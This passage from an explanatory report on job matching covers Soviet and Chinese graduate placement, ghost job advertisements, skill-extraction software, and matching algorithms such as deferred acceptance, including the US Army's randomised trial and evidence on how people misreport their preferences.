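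Enterprises also had good reasons to ask for more people than they needed. The Hungarian economist János Kornai argued that managers of socialist firms worried less about what their inputs cost, because the state would always keep the firm solvent, than about running short and having to cut production. *Lessons in Matchmaking* (Hammond, 1988), a study of job assignment in China, applies this argument to skilled staff. A manager who let an underused engineer go might not find another when the factory needed one. Output targets gave managers another reason to keep spare staff as insurance, since a factory that beat its target could expect a higher one the next year.

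Soviet reformers tried to make labour more expensive in the late 1980s. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that factories covered by a new law would have to count each worker as a cost of 300 roubles a year, or 200 where labour was plentiful. A new pay system, which had already begun that January, required wage rises that the state did not fund. The CIA's *USSR: Modernizing a Reluctant Labor Force* describes enterprises laying off thousands of people to pay for these rises. This suggests that the enterprises had employed more people than they needed, although the layoffs were not limited to graduates.

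The plan's errors showed in the jobs graduates got. By the late Soviet period the country had more engineers than it could use, and colleges sent some of them to posts unrelated to their training, where the rules against transfers kept them. The one-year probation of July 1972 was a partial remedy, but it was officially meant to test the graduate's "work and practical qualities" so that the enterprise could use them properly. Nothing in Grossman's account suggests that anyone used the results to check whether the enterprise had needed such a specialist.

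In January 1977 an official of the state planning committee complained that enterprises were competing to entice workers from each other, and proposed that the local placement bureaus check how many people each employer really needed. His proposal concerned ordinary workers, but the same problem existed with graduates. Grossman doubted that the bureaus would ever do much more than introduce workers to employers, because the labour force was so large and increasingly specialised. Inspectors would also have had to judge a factory's needs from the factory's own records.

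### What teachers knew that the plan did not include

Some colleges had better information than the ministries. In *Recruiting new graduates in Russia*, Horie (2012) studied the papers of a teacher who had trained semiconductor specialists at a technical college in Novosibirsk. The students trained at local companies in their first, third, fourth and fifth years. At least two months before each training period, the college supervisor had to visit the company and agree the programme with a supervisor there. Students often went on to work where they had trained, so they already knew the equipment and the people.

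The teacher kept the list of posts for students graduating in June 1984. It named 14 employers and gave the number of posts at each, the pay terms and whether housing came with the job. The three largest quotas belonged to companies where the department ran placements, and the teacher had corrected all three by hand, lowering one from 14 graduates to 11 and raising the other two from 7 to 10. Horie thinks the teacher could negotiate these changes because of his ties to the companies.

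A list from another year shows how the teacher matched students to jobs. He ranked 43 students by their grades, wrote a proposed employer beside each name, and then discussed it with the student. Horie reproduces 36 of the entries, and more than 30 have a mark showing that the student agreed. One student who did not agree was married with a child. The teacher had proposed a chemical plant in another region for this student, and he changed the proposal to one of the three companies he knew well.

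The teacher also heard how earlier graduates were doing, because he and a colleague sat on a committee that assessed new arrivals at one of the companies. In 1987 four graduates were training there, all in work that matched their speciality. The year before, one graduate had failed the assessment and lost the job.

This evidence comes from one teacher's paperwork and memories, at a college with close links to local industry, so it can't show how common such arrangements were. The ties also favoured employers that the college already knew. But by visiting the workplaces and seeing what happened to his students, the teacher learned things about the jobs that a better form would not have told him. The builders of an AI system could collect some of the same information by asking people a few months into a job what they do, and comparing their answers with the advertisement.

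### China's mismatched scientists and engineers

China's assignment system in the 1980s shows what can happen without such ties. Hammond interviewed eight Chinese scientists and engineers living in the United States and compared their accounts with Chinese documents and press reports. At some universities, an instructor called a *banzhuren*, who had advised the same group of students throughout their degree, matched them to posts on an official list. This instructor knew the students well but often knew only the name and location of the employer. One group of 13 civil engineers went to a construction unit because of its name, but the unit needed chemical engineers, so they had to switch fields.

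Chinese employers asked for 700,000 new graduates in 1986, when only 321,000 existed. Part of this gap was a real shortage, because the Cultural Revolution had nearly halted higher education for a decade. But many of the specialists employers already had were idle. In a survey of over 10,000 technical specialists in Shanghai, 19.8 percent had jobs that did not particularly suit their training, and 25.2 percent had too little work or none. A national survey of more than 30,000 middle-aged technical staff found that employers were making no effective use of 11.2 percent. So much idleness during a shortage is hard to explain unless employers were hoarding people. Employers could also stop staff from leaving, because a move between two state employers needed the consent of both.

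In 1983 the government approved experiments with earlier planning, a one-year probation, and interviews and tests before an employer accepted a graduate. It is unclear how widely these changes took effect, and direct contact between students and employers seems to have remained rare. In 1985 the government let universities arrange most placements themselves, but it reversed this in 1986 because too few graduates were going to priority projects and remote regions. One of Hammond's interviewees said some schools demanded money from employers before sending them a graduate. A designer who relies on teachers for information should therefore be careful about letting them decide who gets a job.

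### Advertisements for jobs that nobody means to fill

Soviet factories asked for too many people partly because extra people cost them little. An extra job advertisement costs an employer even less. *Why is it so hard to find a job now?* (Ng, 2024) mentions the owner of an aircraft-parts company who needed only one new employee but paid a job board $400 a month for three advertisements, so posting the other two cost her nothing more.

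A *ghost job* is an advertised position that does not exist or that the employer does not plan to fill soon. The Congressional Research Service's *"Ghost" Job Postings* (2025) notes that press reports of possible cases go back to at least 2003. According to Grimm's *Ghost Jobs* (2025), employers' main motives are to collect CVs for later, make investors think the company is growing, learn what competitors pay, reassure overworked staff that help is coming, or remind them that they are replaceable.

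In the most recent measurement, the hiring platform Greenhouse classed about 19 percent of jobs advertised on online boards in the second quarter of 2026 as ghost jobs, according to Allwork.Space's *Nearly 1 In 5 Job Ads May Be Fake "Ghost Jobs"* (2026). An earlier Greenhouse study put the share at up to one in five, so it may not have changed much. Platform records are probably the best evidence available because they show what employers did after advertising. However, they can't show what employers intended, and Greenhouse sells hiring software.

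Other estimates have larger problems. In a 2024 survey of 1,641 hiring managers, 40 percent said their company had advertised a ghost job in the past year. A company with one ghost job among 500 advertisements would count, so the figure doesn't show what share of advertisements are ghost jobs. Ng collected about 269,000 reviews of job interviews from the website Glassdoor, had a version of ChatGPT label some of them for signs of a ghost job, and trained a smaller model on those labels to classify the rest. The resulting estimate was up to 21 percent. One sign was that nobody in the interview asked about the applicant's competence or mentioned pay, which could also happen in a bad interview for a real job. Nobody checked whether the jobs were real, and the reviews cover only jobs that led to an interview.

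Many unfilled job advertisements may have been posted in good faith. A commentator quoted by SHRM, an association for human resources staff, suspects that much of the problem is old advertisements that nobody has taken down. Some real jobs take a long time to fill, and others go to an internal candidate. Out-of-date advertisements waste applicants' time as much as deceptive ones do, but the remedies differ. A job board can remove old advertisements by making them expire unless the employer renews them.

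Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) has asked US agencies whether ghost jobs also distort official statistics, pointing out that openings have exceeded hires by 2.2 million a month since 2024. This gap does not measure ghost jobs, because the official survey counts jobs open on the last business day of the month but hires over the whole month. If every opening were real and took two months to fill, openings would still be about twice as high as monthly hires.

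The US Bureau of Labor Statistics collects the survey data directly from employers, not from online advertisements. A post counts as an opening only if there is work to be done, a new employee could start within 30 days, and the employer is looking for candidates outside the workplace. The bureau checked 91,809 reports from June 2021 to May 2022 for companies that had reported the same openings at several sites, and flagged 69 of them, or 0.08 percent, as likely overcounts. This check did not measure whether employers meant to hire. Gallego asked whether the bureau would start recording how long each job had been open, which would help to show whether they did.

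### Qualifications, tasks and software that reads job descriptions

Even a real vacancy can be poorly described. Every line of the 1984 Novosibirsk list had the same speciality code, and almost every line gave the job as "engineer". The *banzhuren* had only a degree and the name of an employer to work from. Modern advertisements are much more detailed, but many still list a degree and years of experience as requirements and include little about the daily work.

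Qualifications are quick for employers to list and easy to check, but filtering by them rejects some people who could do the job and accepts some who can't. In 1985, China began a trial in 51 organisations that required each job to have specified duties, a fixed term and stated pay. The trial seems to have covered existing staff more than new graduates, who needed the information most.

Software can now try to infer skills from job advertisements and CVs. It typically picks out relevant phrases and matches each one to a standard list of skills, so that "kept the books" and "accounts experience" lead to the same entry. When the text mentions one skill, the software may also add others that usually go with it.

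Developers usually measure accuracy by comparing the program's answers with those of people who read the same text. Suppose the readers find 12 skills in an advertisement and the program lists 10, 8 of which the readers also found. The program's *precision*, the share of its answers that are right, is 80 percent, and its *recall*, the share of the readers' skills that it found, is 67 percent. These scores measure how well the program reads the advertisement, so even a program with perfect scores will list a degree as a requirement if the advertisement asks for one that the job doesn't need.

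A buyer should therefore ask what the developer compared the program's output with. Labels from another AI model are weaker evidence than labels from people, and neither is as good as answers from workers who do the job. The program should also keep inferred skills separate from stated ones and let employers and applicants correct them. Otherwise it may reject someone for lacking a skill that it added by mistake.

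### Russia's plan to forecast staffing needs

Russia is returning to central forecasting with much better data than the Soviet planners had. In a list of instructions dated 10 February 2026, the Kremlin told the government to change the law by 15 July 2026 so that the employment data employers already send to the state's Social Fund would also go to the state's online job platform, Work in Russia. The government is to use the data to monitor the labour market and to help forecast the economy's staffing needs over seven years.

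Employment records have an advantage over the lists that Soviet ministries compiled because they show whom employers actually hired and are harder to inflate than requests. But they cover jobs that somebody already fills and contain little about posts that stayed empty. A forecast for 2033 also depends on guesses about which industries will grow and what machines will do by then, and it would lack the local details that Hayek thought no central office could collect. Such a forecast may be good enough to help a college decide whether to train more nurses or more welders, but a poor basis for deciding where a particular nurse should work.

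Under the same instructions, a national council is to look for and revise excessive requirements for education and experience. The platform is also to have a register linking occupations and qualifications to college courses. The register could make vacancies easier to compare, provided the officials who write its entries find out what people in those occupations do.

### Making employers' information more reliable

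The most direct remedy is to require a commitment or a payment from employers when they declare a vacancy. A hospital that enters a post in the Match must take the applicant who matches to it, so it has little reason to invent posts. A job board could charge for each advertisement instead of selling them in bundles, but this would be hard on small employers and on those with hard-to-fill jobs. The owner of the aircraft-parts business in Ng's example kept one advertisement up all year because she could rarely find people with the right skills. A deposit would be fairer if the board returned it when the employer hired someone or closed the vacancy with a credible explanation.

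Russian training contracts bind employers more strongly. Under rules from 2013, an employer that sponsors a student and then fails to provide the promised job must pay the student twice what it spent supporting them. This discourages employers from overstating how many people they need, although an employer that gave little support would owe little. If the penalty were large, employers might ask for too few people, especially when they had to commit years in advance. The penalty would work best for needs that employers can predict.

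Employers' claims about their vacancies can be checked against later hires without any prediction. New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2026 that would require employers to state in each job advertisement whether they intend to fill the job within 90 days, fill it later, or only collect CVs. Employers would also have to remove an advertisement within two weeks of filling the post, according to SHRM. From Day One reported in September that the bill had gone to the governor and would fine employers $2,500 for each publication or website where they failed to disclose their intentions. Ontario adopted a simpler rule, due to start in January 2026, that requires larger employers to say whether a vacancy exists.

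These rules still let employers build up a stock of CVs, as long as they disclose it. It would be difficult to prove that any one statement was false, because plans change, but a pattern is easier to see. If an employer promises a hundred times to hire within 90 days and does so only five times, a platform can show applicants that record or rank its advertisements lower. The platform also needs to know about hires made outside it, or it will penalise honest employers. Payroll data like Russia's could show these hires, although the Kremlin's instructions mention only monitoring and forecasting.

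Trial periods reveal things that neither side could have written down. They come late, though, and if the job turns out to be wrong, a worker who has moved across the country for it is hurt more than the employer. Workers also need to be free to leave during a trial, which the Soviet probation did not clearly allow. Short placements before anyone commits provide much of the same information and do less harm if the match is poor. Soviet rules from 1938 required a student's final placement and diploma project to relate to the job the student was going to.

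Under the 1938 rules, students were also supposed to learn their workplace, post and pay six months before graduating. Stating pay in advance takes little effort, helps people rule out jobs they could not afford to take, and lets them check their first payslip against what they were promised. This only works if the employer gives a figure, but only two of the 14 entries on the Novosibirsk list did, and nearly all the others listed pay as depending on the post.

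## Choosing the rule that turns rankings into assignments

Even when every vacancy is real and everyone has ranked their options honestly, two people can want the same job. A matching system needs a rule to decide who gets it, and different rules can send the same people to different jobs.

In a small example, Ana, Boris and Chen are looking for work, and employers X, Y and Z have one job each. All three workers would rather work for Z than have no job.

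| Who is ranking | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | X | Y | Z |
| Boris | X | Y | Z |
| Chen | Y | X | Z |
| Employer X | Chen | Ana | Boris |
| Employer Y | Boris | Ana | Chen |
| Employer Z | will take anyone | | |

There are six ways to fill the three jobs, and somebody always ends up at Z.

### Discretion and connections in Soviet commissions

A commission could choose any of the six. It might send Ana to X because she has the best marks, or Boris because his wife works nearby, and it might weigh the same reasons differently the next day.

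If Titor is right that the students with the best marks chose first, Soviet commissions had less freedom than this. But the Novosibirsk teacher in Horie's study used his own judgement as well as marks.

Teachers could also influence a student's career before any commission met. According to a declassified CIA report, teachers quickly identified the most talented students and invited them to join scientific circles and special projects. Each year an institution chose a few people, usually four to ten, for graduate study. Full-time graduate students still owed three years in an assigned job when they finished, but Grossman explains that different officials handled their placement. From 1969 the State Committee for Science and Technology supervised it, and the institutions that awarded the degrees decided who went where. A professor who backed a student for graduate study could therefore keep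 that student away from the ordinary commission.

It is harder to say how much political activity mattered. The Communist Party and the Komsomol both had seats on the commission, so its members could easily find out which students had been active and which had been in trouble. But Titor does not include political activity among the things a commission considered, and Grossman does not describe it as a criterion. Political activity may have decided between students with similar marks.

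The evidence on connections, which Russians called *blat*, is also thin. Grossman mentions "pull" only in passing, and favours are rarely recorded. A commission could, for example, do a graduate a favour by permitting them to find their own job, but the number of permits does not show how many were favours. Some employers also had more influence than others because the commission's deputy chair came from the ministry or industry that the college mainly served.

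The main benefit of discretion was that someone could act on facts that did not fit the form, as the Novosibirsk teacher did for the student with a child. But with no fixed rule to check decisions against, a graduate sent to a remote town could not tell whether a classmate had got a better post through higher marks, a sick parent or an uncle in the ministry. This is still a problem in Belarus, where placement commissions assigned 98,000 graduates in 2024, according to Moladzbel's advocacy report *They don't ask you. They assign you* (2026).

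### Taking turns

Serial dictatorship is the easiest rule to explain and check. Workers go in a set order, and each gets the best job left on their own ranking, so they have no reason to lie about their preferences. If the order is Ana, Boris, Chen, then Ana takes X, Boris takes Y and Chen gets Z. No group of workers can trade jobs afterwards in a way that benefits them all.

But the rule ignores what employers want. Chen would rather work at X than at Z, and X would rather have Chen than Ana, so they have a reason to make a private deal. None of the six possible orders produces a stable match in this example.

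The result also depends heavily on how the order of choosing is set. Norway's lottery gave every new doctor the same chance. An order based on performance gives people a reason to work harder. *An Experimental Evaluation of Deferred Acceptance* (Davis, Greenberg and Jones, 2023) describes a trial by Khan, Khwaja and Olken in which some groups of property tax inspectors chose their postings in order of performance, while others kept the existing system. Productivity rose considerably in the groups that chose by performance. But inspectors get new postings repeatedly, so they have a reason to keep performing. A graduate's marks affect only one assignment, and low marks can't be improved once choosing starts.

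### Filling first choices first

Under *immediate acceptance*, employers first consider only the candidates who ranked them first, and those hires are final. They consider candidates who ranked them second only if they still have openings. Ana and Boris both apply to X, which hires Ana. Chen applies to Y and is hired. Boris then applies to Y, which ranked him first but has already hired Chen, so he ends up at Z.

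Boris would have got Y if he had ranked it first, so the rule penalises him for being honest. It also inflates the share of people who get their listed first choice, which makes that share a poor way to compare rules. Boston assigned children to schools in this way until the mid-2000s, and many families got the school at the top of their list. Davis and colleagues point out that this was partly because the rule encouraged families to put a less popular school there.

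Banning immediate acceptance does not necessarily benefit everyone. In *From Immediate Acceptance to Deferred*, Terrier, Pathak and Ren (2026) studied a national ban in England, where 16 local authorities had used the rule for school places and 49 had used deferred acceptance. After the 16 switched to deferred acceptance, the quality of the schools pupils attended fell more for poorer pupils than for richer ones, mainly because fewer poor pupils got into selective schools. This may be because immediate acceptance makes it risky to put a competitive school first, and more families applied to these schools once that risk was gone. A designer who changes the rule should check who benefited from the old one.

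### Deferred acceptance, round by round

Deferred acceptance begins with the same applications, but employers only hold them provisionally. A rejected worker applies to the next job on their list, and an employer can drop an applicant it is holding for one it prefers.

| Round | New applications | What employers do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana and Boris to X, Chen to Y | X holds Ana and rejects Boris. Y holds Chen. |
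| 2 | Boris to Y | Y prefers Boris, so it drops Chen. |
| 3 | Chen to X | X prefers Chen, so it drops Ana. |
| 4 | Ana to Y | Y prefers Boris and rejects Ana. |
| 5 | Ana to Z | Z holds Ana. Nobody is left to apply. |

The holds now become final, so Chen gets X, Boris gets Y and Ana gets Z. Ana would prefer X or Y, but the match is stable because both of those employers have the worker they ranked first and wouldn't agree to a private deal with anyone else.

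Boris and Chen each got their second choice, and each holds the other's first choice. If they swapped, both would be better off and Ana would still be at Z. But X would then have Boris and Y would have Chen, and each employer ranked Ana above the person it would get, so Ana would have justified envy of both of them.

Whether to allow the swap depends on what the employers' rankings represent. If X and Y rank workers by how well they expect them to do the job, the swap would leave both with the person they wanted least. If the rankings are only administrative priorities, such as how near a child lives to a school, it is less obvious that they should block the swap. A rule called *top trading cycles* treats rankings as priorities that people can trade. Each worker points to the job they like best, each job points to its highest-ranked worker, and workers in a loop get the jobs they point to.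 Here Boris points to X, X to Chen, Chen to Y and Y back to Boris, so Boris and Chen get their first choices. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025), a survey of the research, notes that top trading cycles is strategy-proof and efficient for students but can create justified envy, although less often than letting students choose in random order.

| Rule | Ana | Boris | Chen | Who would rather have each other |
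|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | any job | any job | any job | depends on the decision |
| Serial dictatorship (Ana, Boris, Chen) | X | Y | Z | Chen and X |
| Immediate acceptance | X | Z | Y | Boris and Y |
| Deferred acceptance | Z | Y | X | nobody |
| Top trading cycles | Z | X | Y | Ana and X, Ana and Y |

Deferred acceptance is the only one of the four fixed rules that gives nobody their first choice here. This happens because Ana's application to X displaces Boris without helping her in the end. Economists have proposed a version called *efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance*, in which people like Ana can agree in advance to waive objections that would not help them. This version isn't strategy-proof, but that may matter less in practice than in theory. *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (Freer, Klein and Ortega, 2026) compared it with ordinary deferred acceptance and a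 third rule in a laboratory. Parents often misreported their preferences under all three, at rates that did not differ significantly.

### What the theorems guarantee

David Gale and Lloyd Shapley proved in 1962 that a stable match always exists if each worker ranks individual jobs and each employer ranks individual workers. Their proof uses deferred acceptance. The procedure must end because no worker applies to the same employer twice. An employer with one job drops an applicant only for another applicant it ranks higher. So if Ana prefers the job at X to the one she ends up with, she must already have applied for it, and X must have filled it with someone it ranks higher.

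Gale and Shapley also showed that deferred acceptance favors the side that applies. When workers apply, every worker does at least as well as in any other stable match, but no employer would do worse in any other stable match.

The example with three workers has only one stable match, so the result is the same whichever side proposes. If Ana and Z drop out, the result depends on which side proposes. Boris still prefers X and Chen still prefers Y, while X still prefers Chen and Y still prefers Boris. If workers propose, Boris gets X and Chen gets Y. If employers propose, Boris gets Y and Chen gets X. Both matches are stable, and each takes one round to reach.

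These four participants are enough to prove Alvin Roth's 1982 theorem that no stable rule is strategy-proof for both sides. Any stable rule has to pick one of the two matches. If it picks the one workers prefer, X can pretend that it would rather leave the job empty than hire Boris, and the only stable match then gives X its favourite, Chen. If the rule picks the match employers prefer, Boris can pretend that he would accept only the job at X, and the only stable match then gives him that job.

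A designer therefore has to decide which side can safely report its true preferences. When workers propose, no worker can gain by lying, but an employer sometimes can. This seems better than the reverse, because employers usually take part every year and can get advice, while most workers take part once or twice. The choice may have little effect on the assignments, at least in a large market. When Roth and Elliott Peranson redesigned the Match in the 1990s, they found that few participants would get a different result if the other side proposed.

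### Couples and other special cases

Gale and Shapley's guarantee no longer holds when two people want jobs together. Suppose only X and Y are hiring. Dina and Emil will move to the town only if Dina gets X and Emil gets Y. Ana would take either job but prefers X. X ranks Dina above Ana, while Y ranks Ana above Emil.

If the couple get both jobs, Ana and Y would rather be matched with each other. If Ana takes Y, Emil has no job, so Dina gives up X too, and Ana moves there. Y is then free for Emil, and X prefers Dina to Ana, so the couple take both jobs again. The cycle repeats, and no stable match exists.

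A stable match usually exists when couples are few, and the Match's algorithm searches for one. Couples made up about 5 percent of the applicants who submitted lists to the Match in 2026. But couples remove the guarantee that some stable match is best for every worker, and they can let participants gain by misreporting their rankings.

Before running any algorithm, the US Army's personnel managers manually place officers whose spouses are also in the armed forces and others with unusual family circumstances. This allows discretion where a formula works badly, but it also means that other officers cannot compete for those jobs. An organisation that copies the method should say in advance who qualifies and record the reason for each placement. Otherwise, like the Soviet commissions, it will have trouble showing that a desirable posting was not a favour.

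### The US Army trial

The Army has also provided the best evidence of what happens when an organisation replaces managers' judgement with deferred acceptance. Earlier studies mostly followed a single market that changed its rule, or compared markets that differed in other ways. Davis and colleagues (revised August 2025) could compare more than 100 markets because the Army randomly chose which ones would use the algorithm.

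Every year the Army moves over 14,000 officers to new jobs. It divides them into separate markets by rank and occupation, such as infantry captains or logistics majors. Base pay depends on rank and years of service, so pay varies little between the jobs in a market. Officers rank the jobs in their market online, and units rank the officers. Human resources officers called career managers then decide who goes where.

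The trial covered 9,577 officers in 115 markets in the marketplace that opened in October 2019. In the comparison markets, managers typically placed officers with special circumstances first, then paired officers and units that had ranked each other first, and filled the remaining jobs as they saw fit. In the other markets, managers placed the special cases, and then a computer ran officer-proposing deferred acceptance. Managers reviewed the results and changed the assignments of 5 to 10 percent of officers, for instance when someone was not qualified for a job.

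Neither method let officers hold out for a job they wanted. The Army cut the number of jobs to match the number of officers. In the deferred acceptance markets, it also filled in incomplete preference lists, at random or according to its own priorities. About 15 percent of officers in both groups went to jobs they had not ranked. Officers who disliked the result could leave the Army when their contracts allowed, which is one reason the attrition figures matter.

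| Outcome | Managers' choice | Change under deferred acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Officers with justified envy | 9.6% | 3.2 points lower |
| Average position of the job on the officer's list | 7.9 | 1.3 places better |
| Managers' changes to matches, per officer | 1.38 | 0.49 fewer |
| Days from market closing to final match | 25 | 3.4 fewer |
| Officers who said their list always reflected their true preferences | 23.8% | 2.4 points higher |
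| Officers who left by September 2021 | 6.6% | 1.1 points lower |
| Officers who left by September 2022 | 15.1% | no clear difference |
| Top performance rating in the first year | 48.3% | no clear difference |
| Officers promoted by September 2022 | 29.6% | no clear difference |

There is strong evidence that deferred acceptance reduced justified envy, and the measured reduction understates what the algorithm can do. Some markets that were supposed to use it didn't, and a few of the comparison markets did. After adjusting for this, Davis and colleagues estimate that deferred acceptance cut justified envy roughly in half. Most of the remaining envy came from managers overriding the algorithm's assignments. A single override can give many officers justified envy if it fills a popular job with an officer the unit ranked low.

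The saving in managers' work is also convincing. The evidence for an effect on attrition is weaker. The effect had faded by the second year, and the researchers tested several measures of retention, which made it more likely that one would look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the first-year result was no longer statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The improvement in officers' positions on their lists also lost significance after the same correction.

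The survey did not detect higher job satisfaction among officers in the deferred acceptance markets. NBER's short summary of the project, *An Experimental Evaluation of a Matching Market Mechanism*, reports that satisfaction improved significantly, but officers' answers in the full paper do not show this. Only about half of the officers answered the satisfaction questions, because a technical fault delayed the survey.

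The algorithm helped most where the career manager was new. These managers serve for only two or three years, and just over half were handling their first marketplace. In their markets, deferred acceptance raised first-year retention by 1.9 percentage points and promotions by 2.9 points, and the managers finished 6.5 days sooner. Managers with at least a year's experience finished no sooner with it. In their markets, the share of officers still in the Army in September 2020 was 0.9 points lower under deferred acceptance, although there was no clear difference a year later. Davis and colleagues examined many outcomes for each group, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Still, it is plausible that experienced managers had learned to do much of what the algorithm does. An organisation that rotates its managers every two years will often have to rely on the discretion of beginners.

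### Why private deals limited the gains

In both groups, about 46 percent of the matches were between an officer and a unit that had ranked each other first. Deferred acceptance always makes such matches, and the Army had told managers in the comparison markets to try to make them too. Either method would therefore have produced this kind of match for nearly half of the officers.

This would be good news if these officers and units liked each other best. To find out, Davis and colleagues looked at units that had advertised several identical jobs in the same market. Suppose a unit has four identical jobs and ranks an officer first for only one. An officer who wants to join the unit has no reason to prefer that job to the other three, and so should pick it about a quarter of the time. Officers actually picked a job for which the unit had ranked them first more than 90 percent of the time, 44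 percentage points above the highest rate in 10,000 simulations of these choices.

It is very unlikely that so many officers were guessing. Some may have learned which job to pick from the marketplace itself, since it showed officers which jobs had ranked them, though not how highly. An officer who coordinates over identical jobs may still be going to their favourite unit. The test shows that officers and units shared information, but not that officers gave up jobs they preferred.

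The surveys suggest that many officers did not rank their true favorite first. While the market was open, 84 percent of officers in the comparison group said their top-ranked job was the one they would pick if they could have any job. Deferred acceptance raised this share by at most 1.2 points. Once officers had learned their results and had nothing left to gain by appearing honest, only 69 percent said so, with no difference between the groups.

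An officer can have a good reason to do this even though deferred acceptance is supposed to be strategy-proof for workers. The proof assumes that employers' rankings stay the same whatever workers report. Davis and colleagues show what happens when one employer favours people who rank it first. Three officers all prefer job A to B and B to C, and the jobs have no favourites among them, except that B will take anyone who puts it first. An officer who ranks honestly has a one in three chance of each job. An officer who puts B first is certain to get it, if the others are honest. Writing u for how much the officer values each job, lying pays if

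2u(B) > u(A) + u(C).

If A is worth 10 to the officer, B is worth 8 and C is worth nothing, the officer gets an average of 6 by being honest and 8 by lying. In a real market the officer also has to convince the unit, which is easier in an organisation where people expect to meet again.

If private deals limit the algorithm's benefits, it should help more where those deals are harder to make. Davis and colleagues could not observe the conversations, so they grouped markets by how many officers the units usually ranked. Where units ranked few officers, deferred acceptance produced more honest rankings, and its effect on retention lasted two years. This supports the explanation, although units that rank few officers may differ in other ways.

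### What the Army did afterwards

The Army adopted deferred acceptance for all these markets after the trial. Before the 2021 marketplace, it also copied a rule from the Match, requiring officers and units to acknowledge that they should not ask for each other's rankings, but the rule did not work. Pairs who ranked each other first became more common than in the trial, and a majority of the officers surveyed admitted to changing their lists to get such a match. In 2021, 38 percent said their top-ranked job was not their true first choice, up from 30 percent in the trial.

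Other features of the marketplace worked against the rule. The marketplace tells a unit when an officer has placed one of its jobs in the top 10 percent of the available options. More than half of the officers in the trial's comparison group said they had moved a job up their list because of this signal. The Army has kept it on its newer platform, according to the Army Dental Corps' *Army Dentistry Special Edition IPPS A Marketplace Bulletin 2025* (2025). Career managers may not reveal rankings to either side, but one said in *Officers* (Sherwood, 2024) that they try to get every officer a match in which each side ranked the other first. People are likely to arrange such matches if an organisation judges its success by the number of them.

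Units also have a strong incentive to court officers early. Prueitt, a major who recently worked as a career manager, argues in *From Participation to Domination* (2026) that units should start before the marketplace opens, and cites surveys in which units that did ranked higher on officers' lists. This is good advice for any one unit, but if every unit follows it, the Army could get the same drift towards early recruiting that clearinghouses are supposed to stop. Prueitt also cites a 2024 study of over 130 officers, 46 percent of whom felt that units were not genuine with them.

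Experience can still make people more willing to accept the algorithm. The US Navy tried deferred acceptance with 174 of its physicians (Childers, Mingo and colleagues, 2025, *A position assignment experiment among active duty United States Navy physicians*). Before the trial, 38.2 percent of the physicians surveyed preferred it to the usual system of assignment officers. Afterwards, 78.7 percent of participating physicians and 87.8 percent of commands wanted to keep it. The two surveys did not cover exactly the same people, and satisfied participants may have been more likely to reply, but the difference is large.

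In 2024 the Army began to test assigning some captains using only the officers' preferences, without asking units for rankings. The test covers captains who have not yet held the jobs that the Army considers essential to their development. The Army mainly wanted to reduce the workload on units, which might have to interview hundreds of officers within six weeks. The change is also a more drastic answer to the problem of private deals, because a captain gains nothing by promising to rank a unit first if the unit's opinion has no effect. The Army still needs a way to choose between two captains who want the same job, and using a lottery or an order of merit would make the system close to serial dictatorship.

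The Army can ignore units' rankings because it orders officers to their posts, so a unit that dislikes the result cannot hire someone else. In an ordinary labour market, an employer that disliked the result would stop taking part. Such a market therefore has to use employers' rankings and accept some private deals, though it can avoid showing employers how workers ranked them.

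## Getting truthful preferences and applications

Some matching rules reward false reports. Under immediate acceptance, Boris ends up at Z if he ranks the three jobs honestly, but Y hires him ahead of Chen if he lists Y first.

Chen could guard against this by listing X first, since X prefers Chen to Ana. But if Boris were honest, Chen would have given up Y, Chen's favourite, unnecessarily. Each has to guess what the other will write, which favours people who know a lot about their competitors.

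Under deferred acceptance, an honest list gets Boris the job at Y, and no false list would get him the job at X. If he listed only X, it would still keep Ana, Y would keep Chen, and Boris would have no job.

A designer can undo this protection by adding a step after the match, such as letting Boris and Chen swap jobs because both would like to. *School Choice with Consent* (Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten, 2022) describes a 2015 case in which an Amsterdam court refused to let pupils swap school places they had got through a form of deferred acceptance. One of the court's reasons was that pupils who expected to swap would rank popular schools highly, whether or not they wanted them, and use the places to bargain.

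Employers can sometimes gain under deferred acceptance by leaving acceptable workers off the bottom of their lists. In *Truncation Strategies in Two-Sided Matching Markets*, Castillo and Dianat had laboratory participants act as employers and told them everyone's preferences. Participants could submit their true list or shorten it, and 56 percent of the lists were true. They did not shorten their lists more often when they stood to gain from it, but they did so less often when they risked cutting too far and ending up with nobody.

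### Misreporting when there is nothing to gain

Couples and other special cases keep the Match from being perfectly strategy-proof for applicants, but very few of them could gain by misreporting their preferences. Roth and Peranson simulated five years of the Match and found between 0 and 9 such applicants a year, out of about 20,000 to 25,000, as Rees-Jones (2016) notes in *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*.

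Some applicants misreport anyway. Rees-Jones surveyed students at 23 medical schools in 2012, after they had submitted their lists but before they knew their results. Of the 561 who had ranked at least two programmes, 17 percent said their list was not the true order of their preferences. Five percent said they had ranked strategically, and 11 percent gave another reason, often a partner or where they wanted to live. Many of the 11 percent may have taken "preferences" to mean their opinion of the programmes alone, so 5 percent is the safer estimate of how many misreported strategically.

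People may not admit to a mistake, or know that they made one, so Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, gave 1,714 medical students a task with a right answer shortly after they had submitted their real lists. Each student applied to five imaginary programmes and received a gift card worth between $7.50 and $50, depending on which programme accepted them. The researchers told the students that the Match's algorithm would decide the placements, so the best strategy was to rank the programmes by the value of the card.

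In this task, 23.3 percent of the students misreported their preferences by ranking the programmes in another order or leaving some out. They earned $18.20 on average, compared with $22.80 for the others. The researchers had given each student a random test score, and those with low scores misreported more and had worse chances, which explains part of the gap. The stakes were much lower than in the Match, but behaviour in the task does seem to be related to behaviour in the Match. Of the students who said they had misreported in the Match, 33.0 percent also misreported in the task, compared with 22.6 percent of the rest.

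The clearest evidence from real decisions comes from Israel, where psychology departments began filling graduate places through deferred acceptance in 2014. Some programmes offered the same place with and without a scholarship, and applicants ranked the two versions separately. The scholarship was prestigious and had no conditions, and the departments would not see applicants' rankings, so hardly anyone could have had a good reason to prefer the place without the money.

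Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, examined the 704 lists from 2014 and 2015 that included the unfunded version of a place also offered with a scholarship. In 137 of them, or 19.5 percent, the applicant ranked the unfunded version above the funded one or left the funded one out. Every email from the matching system had told applicants to be truthful. The website also showed a warning when someone ranked only one version of a place, yet 68 lists still omitted the funded version.

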